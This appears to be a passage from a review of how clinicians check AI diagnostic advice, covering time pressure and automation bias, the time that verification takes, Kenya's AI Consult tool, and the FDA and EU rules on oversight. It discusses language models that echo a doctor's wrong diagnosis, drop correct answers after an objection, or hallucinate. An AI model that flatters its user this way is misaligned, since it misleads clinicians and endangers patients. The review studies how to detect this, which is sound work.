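The trials by Everett and colleagues and by the Pakistani researchers allowed at least ten minutes per case, and the doctors had no other tasks. In a busy clinic, ten minutes may have to cover the whole consultation. Time pressure could make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, and it limits how much of an answer they can check.

### Pathologists against a ten-second timer

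Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown, after which the image blurred but the experts could still answer. The AI was an image-reading program rather than a language model. It was highly accurate on about half of the images, and its errors were real rather than planted.

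With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the timer and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also counted how often the AI changed a judgement that matters for treatment. One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one, while 29 replaced a wrong judgement with the AI's correct one. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though it reduced the average error.

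The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. It therefore can't be compared with the 44% of correct diagnoses that clinicians gave up in the skin cancer data when the AI was wrong. As in the skin cancer data, some of the 38 changes may come from judging the same image a second time.

These overturned judgements were equally common with and without the timer, at 19 of 280 estimates in each case. But with so few of them, the experiment could easily have missed a rise or fall of about four percentage points.

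Errors looked larger under time pressure. The final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points in the 19 cases with the timer and 19.4 points in the 19 cases without it. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance. A rough calculation from the spread of the errors gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −4 to +21 points, so it could be due to chance.

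### How far the experts moved towards the AI

In a later analysis of the same data, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, examined how much the AI's estimate influenced the experts. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose an expert first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the expert's final estimate is 30%. The expert has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the expert had kept the first estimate, 1 if the expert had adopted the AI's, and −0.5 if the expert had gone down to 10%.

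Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's estimate. If the AI's estimate is 40%, an expert who moves from 20% to 30% again scores 0.5. But an expert who moves from 20% to 10%, away from the AI, scores 0.25, which looks like mild reliance.

On this measure, reliance averaged 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a regression, the weight of the AI's estimate similarly rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But hurried estimates are probably also less consistent, and that alone could produce some of this shift.

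Relying more on the AI can be reasonable. If two independent estimates are equally good, it makes sense to take the midpoint. The experts also seemed somewhat able to tell when the AI was right, since they gave its estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. But an expert who ignored the AI and did better on the second try would also appear to have followed it when it was right.

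### Why false confirmation seemed to weaken

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse. They looked at cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. The closer the AI's estimate was to the expert's first one, the closer the final estimate was to the AI's. For each extra point between the AI's estimate and the first one, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without time pressure and 0.56 points further with it. The researchers concluded that time pressure had weakened the link between false confirmation and acceptance of the AI's advice.

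A simpler explanation is that hurried experts gave the AI more weight, which would weaken the link even if the AI's agreement had no special effect on them. Suppose again that the expert says 20% and the AI says 40%. An expert who gives the AI a weight of 0.35 ends at 27%, which is 13 points from the AI, or 0.65 of the original gap. An expert who gives it a weight of 0.44 ends at 28.8%, which is 11.2 points away, or 0.56 of the gap. The reported figures are also 0.65 and 0.56.

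Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce the link, so they also compared cases by how close the AI's advice was to the expert's first estimate. Among wrong final estimates, the AI's weight was 0.60 when its advice was within 15 points of the first estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. The experts were also more confident when the AI was close (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24). This is better evidence that agreement matters, although the two sets of cases differed in other ways. They did not repeat this comparison with and without the timer, so it is unclear from this experiment whether time pressure makes false confirmation better or worse.

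The results are consistent if hurried experts rely somewhat more on the AI, whether or not it agrees with them. Suppose the true value is 15%, the expert first says 20% and the AI says 60%. If the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41, their final answer is about 36%. With a weight of 0.48, it is about 39%. Both answers are on the wrong side of 25%, so the number of overturned judgements stays the same. The error grows by only 3 points in this example, so greater reliance probably doesn't explain the whole 8-point difference.

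The experiment gives moderate evidence that experts rely more on AI when they have seconds to judge an image. It is much weaker evidence about how a doctor decides whether a patient has reflux or a heart attack. The AI had not seen the experts' estimates, so it could not echo them, and it gave a number rather than a persuasive argument. Pressure in a clinic also comes more from the number of waiting patients than from a countdown.

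### How long checking takes

Checking an answer against a source is slow. In the validation of VeriFact, clinicians took almost two and a half minutes to label each statement against a hospital record. *Clean & Clear* (2025) timed clinicians as they looked up answers in guidelines. They took 90 seconds per question by hand and 34 seconds with a chatbot, including typing, though the chatbot's answer may need checking too.

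Reading the whole record takes even longer. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated primary care record, while GPT-4 summarised one in 16 seconds. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* cites an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent over five minutes reviewing each chart. A doctor who has to read the whole record to check a summary saves no time by using it.

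Reviewing an AI draft can be faster or slower than writing from scratch, depending on the document. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to write documents themselves or to review and edit AI drafts. The 17 who took part worked on six simulated patients. With AI drafts, they were 59 seconds faster on discharge summaries (95% confidence interval from 151 seconds faster to 32 slower) but 53 seconds slower on referrals (from 7 seconds faster to 113 slower). A summary took more than seven minutes to write by hand and a referral less than three, so there was less time to save on the referral. The doctors also already knew the case when they started the referral, because they had just written the same patient's summary.

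AI drafts have saved more time on longer texts. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians needed 5.1 minutes to review an AI-drafted leaflet and 18.5 minutes to write one themselves. But a leaflet contains no facts about an individual patient, so the reviewer has no patient record to search.

Clinicians might use time saved elsewhere to check the AI's output. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an AI tool with 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists. Their total time hardly changed, and the senior clinicians checked the AI's output more actively than the junior ones. The clinicians were more confident with the tool, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate.

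Links to sources shorten a check only if they lead to the right passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that a reader may still have to search the cited document for the sentence that supports a claim, and that the mere presence of a citation can falsely reassure them. It tests whether models can support their claims with exact quotations, which a doctor could read in seconds.

### Interruptions and ignored alerts

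Doctors rarely have a long stretch of time to check a diagnosis. Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, followed 20 US emergency physicians through one shift each in 2019. The physicians spent 34% of the shift at the computer and 27% with patients. They typically spent another 1.3 hours on the computer after the shift ended. According to the review *Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records*, clinicians switch tasks about 1.4 times a minute in emergency departments and 0.9 times a minute in clinics.

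Many of these switches are part of the same piece of work. Interruptions by other people or events are rarer. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) cites rates of 9.7 an hour for emergency physicians and 3.9 for primary care physicians. At those rates, a 20-second look at the record will usually be uninterrupted, while an emergency physician who spends ten minutes checking can expect one or two interruptions.

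Whether interruptions cause wrong diagnoses is less clear. In three experiments, Alajaji and colleagues interrupted trainee doctors as they diagnosed written cases. The first used puzzles as interruptions, the second used realistic requests from colleagues, and the third added time pressure. The interrupted doctors were no less accurate in any of the experiments. They took longer in all three, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* likewise found no link between switching tasks and accuracy in reading ECGs for signs of a heart attack. However, these experiments tested diagnosis and ECG reading, not the checking of AI answers. A doctor interrupted halfway through checking an AI answer might forget which statements are still unchecked.

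Observational research doesn't settle the question either. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, only one of which had directly examined errors in the task.

Doctors also ignore many warnings. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of the physicians surveyed found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted dismissing alerts unread. The hospital then cut less important alerts by about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49–96% for warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a medical centre that showed 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, which would leave about four that mattered.

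*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that overriding an alert isn't necessarily careless. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode a blood pressure alert 59.6% of the time, most often because they planned to measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Override rates therefore can't show how many alerts clinicians wrongly ignored. But clinicians would probably be just as impatient with a program that flags many correct statements in AI answers.

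### A time budget for one consultation

A worked example can show what fits into a short consultation. It rests on these assumptions:

- The doctor can spend two minutes of a ten-minute consultation on checking.
- The AI's answer makes eight claims, four about the patient and four about medicine in general. Masimov and colleagues had almost eight accepted or flagged claims per answer.
- Checking a claim about the patient takes 20 seconds, and looking up a medical claim takes 90.
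- Of all claims, 5% are wrong, and the doctor recognises every wrong claim they check.
- Two of the eight claims, one of each kind, would change the doctor's next step if they turned out to be wrong.
- An automatic detector catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones.

In 100 consultations, the answers contain 800 claims. Of these, 40 are wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones would affect the next step.

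| What the doctor checks | Average time per consultation | Wrong claims missed in 100 consultations | Missed claims that affect the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7 min 20 s | 0 | 0 |
| Claims about the patient only | 1 min 20 s | 20 | 5 |
| Flagged claims only | 59 s | 8 | 2 |
| Only claims that would change the next step | 1 min 50 s | 30 | 0 |

Checking everything takes nearly four times as long as the doctor has. If the doctor checks the claims about the patient first, 40 seconds remain, which isn't enough for even one guideline search. Using a chatbot for the searches would cut the full check to 3 minutes 36 seconds, which is still too long. The 20-second estimate is also optimistic, because at the pace of the VeriFact clinicians, the four claims about the patient alone would take almost ten minutes.

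Checking only flagged claims can save time, but the doctor may miss errors that the detector doesn't flag. The program that Masimov and colleagues tested caught an estimated 39% of wrong claims and flagged about 2% of correct ones. If it did equally well on claims about patients, the doctor would spend about 18 seconds per consultation but miss about 24 wrong claims, six of which would affect the next step. Running the program with several search methods could help the doctor decide which flags to check first. Of the distinct claims flagged with all four methods, 56% were wrong, compared with 26% of those flagged with only one.

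Checking by consequence misses the most errors in total but none that would change the next step. For the man with chest pain, the doctor would check the claims that his ECG was normal and that a normal ECG rules out a heart attack. Opening the record takes 20 seconds and shows that nobody has done an ECG. The doctor can then order one without looking up how often reflux causes burning pain, because the answer wouldn't remove the need for the test.

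The zero in the last row assumes that the doctor picks the right claims, and a doctor who is already convinced of reflux may not. The table also leaves out anything the answer fails to mention, such as a heart attack. It is therefore safer to start with the patient's symptoms than with the answer, and ask which dangerous condition could explain them and what has ruled it out. A claim that is unimportant now can also matter later. A wrong statement about a drug allergy may not affect today's ECG, but it could harm the man if it stays in his notes.

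A blind query, which leaves out the doctor's suspected diagnosis, fits into the available time more easily than most checks. If the doctor is going to ask the model only once, leaving out "I think this is reflux" takes no extra time. The doctor needs extra time only to discuss the suspected diagnosis with the model afterward.

### Whether faster automatic checks solve the problem

One reply is that doctors don't need the time because software can do the checking in seconds. Some automatic checks are fast. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity and adds about 0.013 seconds to an answer that takes 0.64 seconds to generate. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a check that doesn't need access to that activity. A second model reads the answer instead, which takes 0.06 to 0.2 seconds on a data-centre processor.

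Methods that ask the same question repeatedly are slower. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) measured an average of 5.9 seconds for semantic entropy, even with the extra answers generated in parallel. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) roughly estimates, from published settings, 20 seconds or more per passage with five extra answers. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025), the extra answers added only about 40% to generation time. The delay therefore depends heavily on the model, the hardware and how much runs in parallel.

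Long answers add to the delay. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that semantic entropy for a whole answer can't show which claim is doubtful, so a program must split the answer and test each claim separately. At 5.9 seconds each, checking eight claims one after another would take about 47 seconds.

Delays of this length can still matter. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes at a group of clinics in Nairobi. The clinics chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because they found that fast feedback mattered more than the better answers a slower reasoning model might give. They had first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found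 it uncomfortable to take it back. The tool now runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes, so the clinician can keep working.

Even if the check is instant, the doctor still has to deal with the flags. In the worked example, the 59 seconds for flagged claims is all human time, so a detector with fewer false alarms would shorten it but a faster one wouldn't. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians may start ignoring alerts if the tool raises them too readily. AI Consult therefore interrupts clinicians only for serious safety concerns, which appear as a red alert that they must acknowledge. Moderate concerns appear as a yellow bell, which they can open or ignore.

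## Observation of AI diagnosis in everyday practice

Doctors' everyday use of AI is harder to study than their use of it in experiments, where researchers can choose the cases and plant the errors. Most of the evidence on everyday use comes from doctors' own accounts and from a network of clinics in Kenya that logs its AI tool's output.

### How doctors say they check

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) report interviews, held between March and June 2026, with 17 doctors in south-west Germany who were training as general practitioners. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly in free apps on their own devices. Their most common use was getting ideas for a differential diagnosis. Twelve said they compared the answers with guidelines or standard reference works, nine relied on their own medical knowledge, six opened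 the sources the AI cited, and six questioned the AI about its answer.

Doctors can use their own knowledge to catch an AI's hallucinations, but that knowledge is a poor check on whether the AI is repeating their expectations. A doctor who already suspects reflux will find an AI diagnosis of reflux plausible. Guidelines also can't settle whether a particular patient has reflux.

Nine of the trainees used AI to check a view they had already formed. One said that a hospital doctor can call a senior colleague, but in general practice nobody is at hand, so they ask the AI and "really just want it confirmed". Seven of the nine also mentioned checking guidelines or reference works. The trainee who wanted confirmation mentioned only their own knowledge as a check, though they may have made other checks that they didn't describe in the interview.

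Nine of the 17 trainees mentioned that AI can create false security, and nine used it to check their own view, but only four did both. One trainee pointed out that a suggestive prompt can reinforce what the doctor already believes. The 17 were from a group of 48 invited trainees, and all of them used AI, so the proportions may be quite different among doctors in general.

### Why questioning the same model is a weak check

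One trainee described telling the AI that they had learned something different and asking what it thought. The AI's reply to such a question is partly a response to the objection. Some models change their answer after nearly every objection and others after very few, so whether the answer changes may depend more on the model than on the patient.

Some trainees had noticed that the AI sounds certain and corrects itself only when someone contradicts it. The correction may be valid, but a model that changes its answer after most objections will also change correct ones. If the model repeats "reflux", that isn't much reassurance either, because the doctor's original remark is still in the conversation and may still influence the answer. It is more useful to ask for something the doctor can check, such as which of the man's findings reflux doesn't explain.

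Four trainees said they discard the AI's answer if it keeps contradicting what they know. This is sensible when the AI has a guideline wrong. But a model that tends to agree with its user rarely contradicts them, so a doctor who discards a contradiction loses the most informative answer the model can give.

A survey from late 2024 is more reassuring. For *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues questioned 75 people in several countries, and 37 had encountered AI hallucinations. When asked how they dealt with them, 51 people (85% of those who answered) said they checked outside sources, 12 said they consulted colleagues, and only one reported telling the model about its mistake.

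Only 23 of the 75 respondents were physicians, and respondents had encountered hallucinations far more often in literature reviews than in diagnosing patients. Because the question was about what people do about hallucinations, the 85% may not apply to answers that look fine, as an echo of the doctor's own diagnosis usually does.

### What the Kenyan clinics recorded

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. In the first version of the clinics' tool, AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button to get feedback on their notes. Since January 2025 the tool has run automatically and shown a green, yellow or red signal.

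Both versions used GPT-4o and gave it the clinician's notes, including the diagnosis if the clinician had already entered one. When the notes include a diagnosis, the tool's agreement with it isn't an independent second opinion. GPT-4o was also one of the models that Lopez and colleagues found easiest to sway. However, AI Consult's task is to look for problems, which may make it less likely to agree with the clinician than a chatbot that is only given the clinician's opinion.

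*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied the first version of the tool through usage logs and staff interviews. Between February and October 2024, its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Some clinicians skipped it when a case looked familiar, and ten said they used it only occasionally, often to confirm their decisions. So the tool could not catch errors in many of the cases where the clinician felt sure.

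Clinicians gave a thumbs up or down to 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors independently reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found hallucinations in 3.4% of the responses and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Clinicians' ratings can't replace such a review, partly because a clinician has no reason to give a thumbs down when the tool repeats their own wrong diagnosis.

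A review's result also depends on who does it and what they count as harmful. Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, though one case had too little documentation to judge. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in a sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews probably applied different standards. For example, the independent doctors counted the omission of an important possible diagnosis as harmful, while the quality team reserved its lowest score for actively harmful advice.

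### Whether clinicians followed good and bad advice

In the independent review, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. The reviewers also found safety concerns in the clinicians' original notes for 547 visits, and the AI's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

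Part of this gap may have a simpler explanation. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such an error stays in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas helpful advice usually requires the clinician to make a change, and clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all visits.

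These endorsements resemble false confirmation, but determining whether the model was echoing the clinician would require seeing what it would have recommended from the same notes without the clinician's plan.

### How reliable a green light was

In early 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to about half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran silently, so researchers could see which signals it would have shown. Korom and colleagues had physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits without telling them which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7–24%), or about one fewer error per 18 visits.

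The physicians' ratings also show how often the diagnosis was wrong or seriously incomplete after each final signal.

| Tool's last signal about the diagnosis | Share of diagnoses with a meaningful error |
|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% |
| Yellow | 35.3% |
| Red | 46.2% |

Errors were more common in diagnoses with a red light than in those with a green light, but one in five green-light diagnoses still contained an error. More than half of the red-light diagnoses contained no error, so a clinician who leaves a red alert unresolved may well be right.

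These error rates are uncertain because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance on diagnostic errors, measured by kappa, was only 0.23, so some of the errors recorded despite a green light may be differences of opinion. The physicians also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, which could have made their diagnoses look better justified. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

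Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit, compared with 13.0 without it. Most of the extra time came in visits where the tool ran many times, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to its feedback.

### What happened to patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients in a randomized trial at the same clinics, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

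Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. Median visit time was 11 minutes in both groups.

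The quality of the notes improved more clearly than 14-day outcomes did. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Better decisions may make little difference to outcomes at 14 days if most patients recover anyway, or the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. But reviewing red alerts doesn't reveal wrong diagnoses that the AI accepted, because accepting a diagnosis doesn't trigger an alert.

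### How a health system can look for echoes

Agweyu and colleagues argue that health systems should monitor AI tools continuously, because companies often update their models and performance can drift. Penda already logs every response, tracks how many visits end with an unresolved red alert, and can run the tool without showing clinicians its output. None of this directly measures whether the AI echoes the clinician's expectations, but a health system could add checks that do.

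The simplest check is a paired-prompt test before each model update, running the same local cases with and without a doctor's wrong opinion. Penda designed AI Consult so that it can easily swap one model for another. Because models differ so much in how readily they follow a clinician, a swap could greatly reduce or increase echoing without anyone noticing.

The health system could also run blind queries in the background on real visits. The software would send the model the findings without the clinician's diagnosis or plan, store the answer, and later compare it with the answer the clinician saw. Suppose the answer the clinician saw agrees with the clinician's diagnosis in 900 of 1,000 visits, and the blind answer agrees in 750. Including the clinician's diagnosis and plan then raised agreement by 15 percentage points. Some answers would differ by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to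 produce so large a gap in one direction.

The extra queries would be cheap. GPT-4o cost about half a US cent per visit in the 2024 safety review and four cents per patient in the trial. Expert time costs far more, so reviewers could start with visits where the blind answer disagreed with the clinician but the visible one agreed. They would also need to check a random sample of the remaining visits, because both answers could agree with the clinician and still be wrong.

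During the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to AI Consult. The tool was running silently and had raised several red alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely. A later review found that the alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. A hospital that runs silent queries should decide in advance who will see a dangerous disagreement between the AI and the clinician, and how quickly.

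Reviewers should write down their own diagnosis from the findings before they see the clinician's or the AI's, since either could sway them. Even then, reviewers will sometimes disagree. When Kim and colleagues had seven medical experts label the types of hallucination in AI answers about 20 cases, the overlap between two experts' labels averaged only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Kenyan safety review, the doctors first had to match a panel's judgements on 30 practice records, yet one doctor still contributed 10 of the 37 most serious concerns. Having two people review each important case makes it easier to notice an unusually strict or lenient reviewer.

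A health system should also be careful about what it rewards. Penda told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with such an alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The comparisons probably got more clinicians to read the alerts, but they could encourage clinicians to change a correct decision just to clear an alert, and they do nothing about wrong diagnoses that get a green light.

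Incident reports help investigate single cases but are a poor measure of how common errors are. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten-week study, while the physicians' ratings imply that roughly 30% of diagnoses contained a meaningful error, which would be about 12,000 of the 39,849 visits. Most of these errors probably did no serious harm.

One report described a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, for whom the AI tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative. To find out whether the AI was echoing the clinician in such a case, investigators need to know exactly what the clinician had entered before the AI answered.

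### Why the final diagnosis can mislead

A hospital that validates an AI by comparing its answers with the final diagnoses in patients' records may get a distorted result, because the AI may have influenced those diagnoses. The agreeable model from the earlier calculation shows how bad the distortion can be. In 100 cases where the doctor suspects reflux, the model's answers divide as follows.

| AI's answer | Patient has reflux | Patient has something else |
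|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the doctor | 57 | 24 |
| Disagrees with the doctor | 3 | 16 |

Suppose the doctors record reflux whenever the AI agrees, and order further tests only when it disagrees. The AI will appear to be right in all 81 cases where it agreed, although 24 of those patients have something else. The tests will show that it was right in 16 of the 19 cases where it disagreed. It will therefore appear to be right in 97 of 100 cases, although it was right in only 73.

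Some of the 24 patients would return or go to another hospital, and their records might eventually show the right diagnosis. But the first hospital may never hear about those who go elsewhere.

Success stories have the same problem. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect, but only because the officer had referred the child. If she and the tool had both missed it, the child would have gone home without a specialist's diagnosis to contradict them.

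Reviewers can check some AI tools against a standard that the AI didn't influence. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026), in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, introduced an AI tool for newborn care at two public health facilities in Kenya. Comparing such a tool's advice with the national protocols would help reviewers judge whether a treatment suits a given condition, but not whether the newborn has that condition.

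To estimate how many errors the AI confirms, a hospital has to follow up some of the patients on whom the doctor and the AI agreed. In the example, if it investigated a random 20 of the 81 patients, it would expect to find about six with something other than reflux, which scales up to an estimate of 24 among all 81. The sample must be random because doctors would probably choose patients whose diagnoses they already doubted.

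Doctors can't justify invasive tests on patients who seem well, so follow-up often means a phone call. Penda called patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% responded. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted. A patient who doesn't come back may still have had the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

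The randomized trial handled this better. Its researchers called patients on days 3 and 14 and lost contact with only about 1% of them. The doctors who judged treatment failure didn't know whether the clinician had used AI and didn't see its advice, so the AI could not directly influence their judgement. But 14 days is too short to reveal every missed diagnosis, and a patient can recover from a minor illness even if the clinician and the AI both misdiagnosed it.

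## Legal and official texts on the clinician's check

In the United States, software that suggests diagnoses can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check its suggestions. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. It isn't legally binding, but it shows companies which products FDA intends to regulate.

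### What the doctor must be able to review

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a raw ECG tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Finally, its maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

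To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also identify anything unknown about the patient, such as missing data. For the man with chest pain, if the tool listed "ECG: none recorded" next to its answer, his doctor would be more likely to notice an invented normal ECG.

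The FDA's approach assumes that the reasons a doctor can see are the ones that produced the recommendation. That is usually true of a program that applies a published guideline to a patient's test results, but Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a language model's explanation can leave out a remark that affected its answer. The man's doctor might confirm that the burning pain and the heavy meal are in the record, and never learn that the remark "I think this is reflux" had determined the ranking.

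The criterion also concerns what the maker intends, which may differ from what doctors do. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the criterion, but the agency sets no minimum for how many errors doctors must catch. A company could supply all the recommended information even if few doctors read it.

### When a decision is too urgent

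One of FDA's examples closely resembles the tools that doctors use for second opinions. The software uses a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to offer a differential diagnosis, which the professional reviews and finalises. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against this software if it meets the other criteria, even when it names only one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable.

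By contrast, software that uses reported ECG changes and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack is a device, partly because it supports a time-critical decision. Similarly, FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems, but not for software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

The man's case fits both examples. His doctor wants an ordinary differential diagnosis, but whether it lists reflux or a heart attack first could affect an urgent decision. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". The 2026 revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, but this changed little in practice.

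FDA justifies the limit by saying that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also says that automation bias increases in such situations. The timed experiment with pathologists moderately supports this.

Even when a decision isn't urgent, a clinician can have too little time to check the AI's answer. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the underlying guidelines or studies. In the earlier time budget, fully checking one answer took more than seven minutes. A doctor who did this for 20 patients a day would need almost two and a half hours.

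### Possible changes for generative AI

In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text or images). The paper says it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. FDA took comments until 19 October.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA paper's framework for judging risk, which has two factors: how strongly a tool directs its user towards an action, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Neither factor distinguishes an echo of the clinician's view from an independent answer. If a patient is having a heart attack, "Reflux is the most likely diagnosis" is equally directive and equally dangerous whether or not the model copied it from the doctor.

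Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. How well this would work depends on what companies monitor. For example, comparing the AI's answers with the diagnoses in patients' records would miss many false confirmations.

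### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires every "high-risk" AI system to allow effective human oversight, and doesn't exempt a tool because a doctor can check it. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The company that provides the system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The company can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

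Awareness may not help much, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the first Pakistani trial. Article 14 does require oversight to be effective, and a regulator could read that as requiring evidence that doctors catch errors. But the article doesn't specify a test or a minimum share of errors they must catch.

When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act generally forbids acting on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. It has no such rule for diagnosis. Requiring a second doctor for every AI-assisted diagnosis would be impractical, but the biometric rule shows that EU lawmakers did not always consider one human overseer enough.

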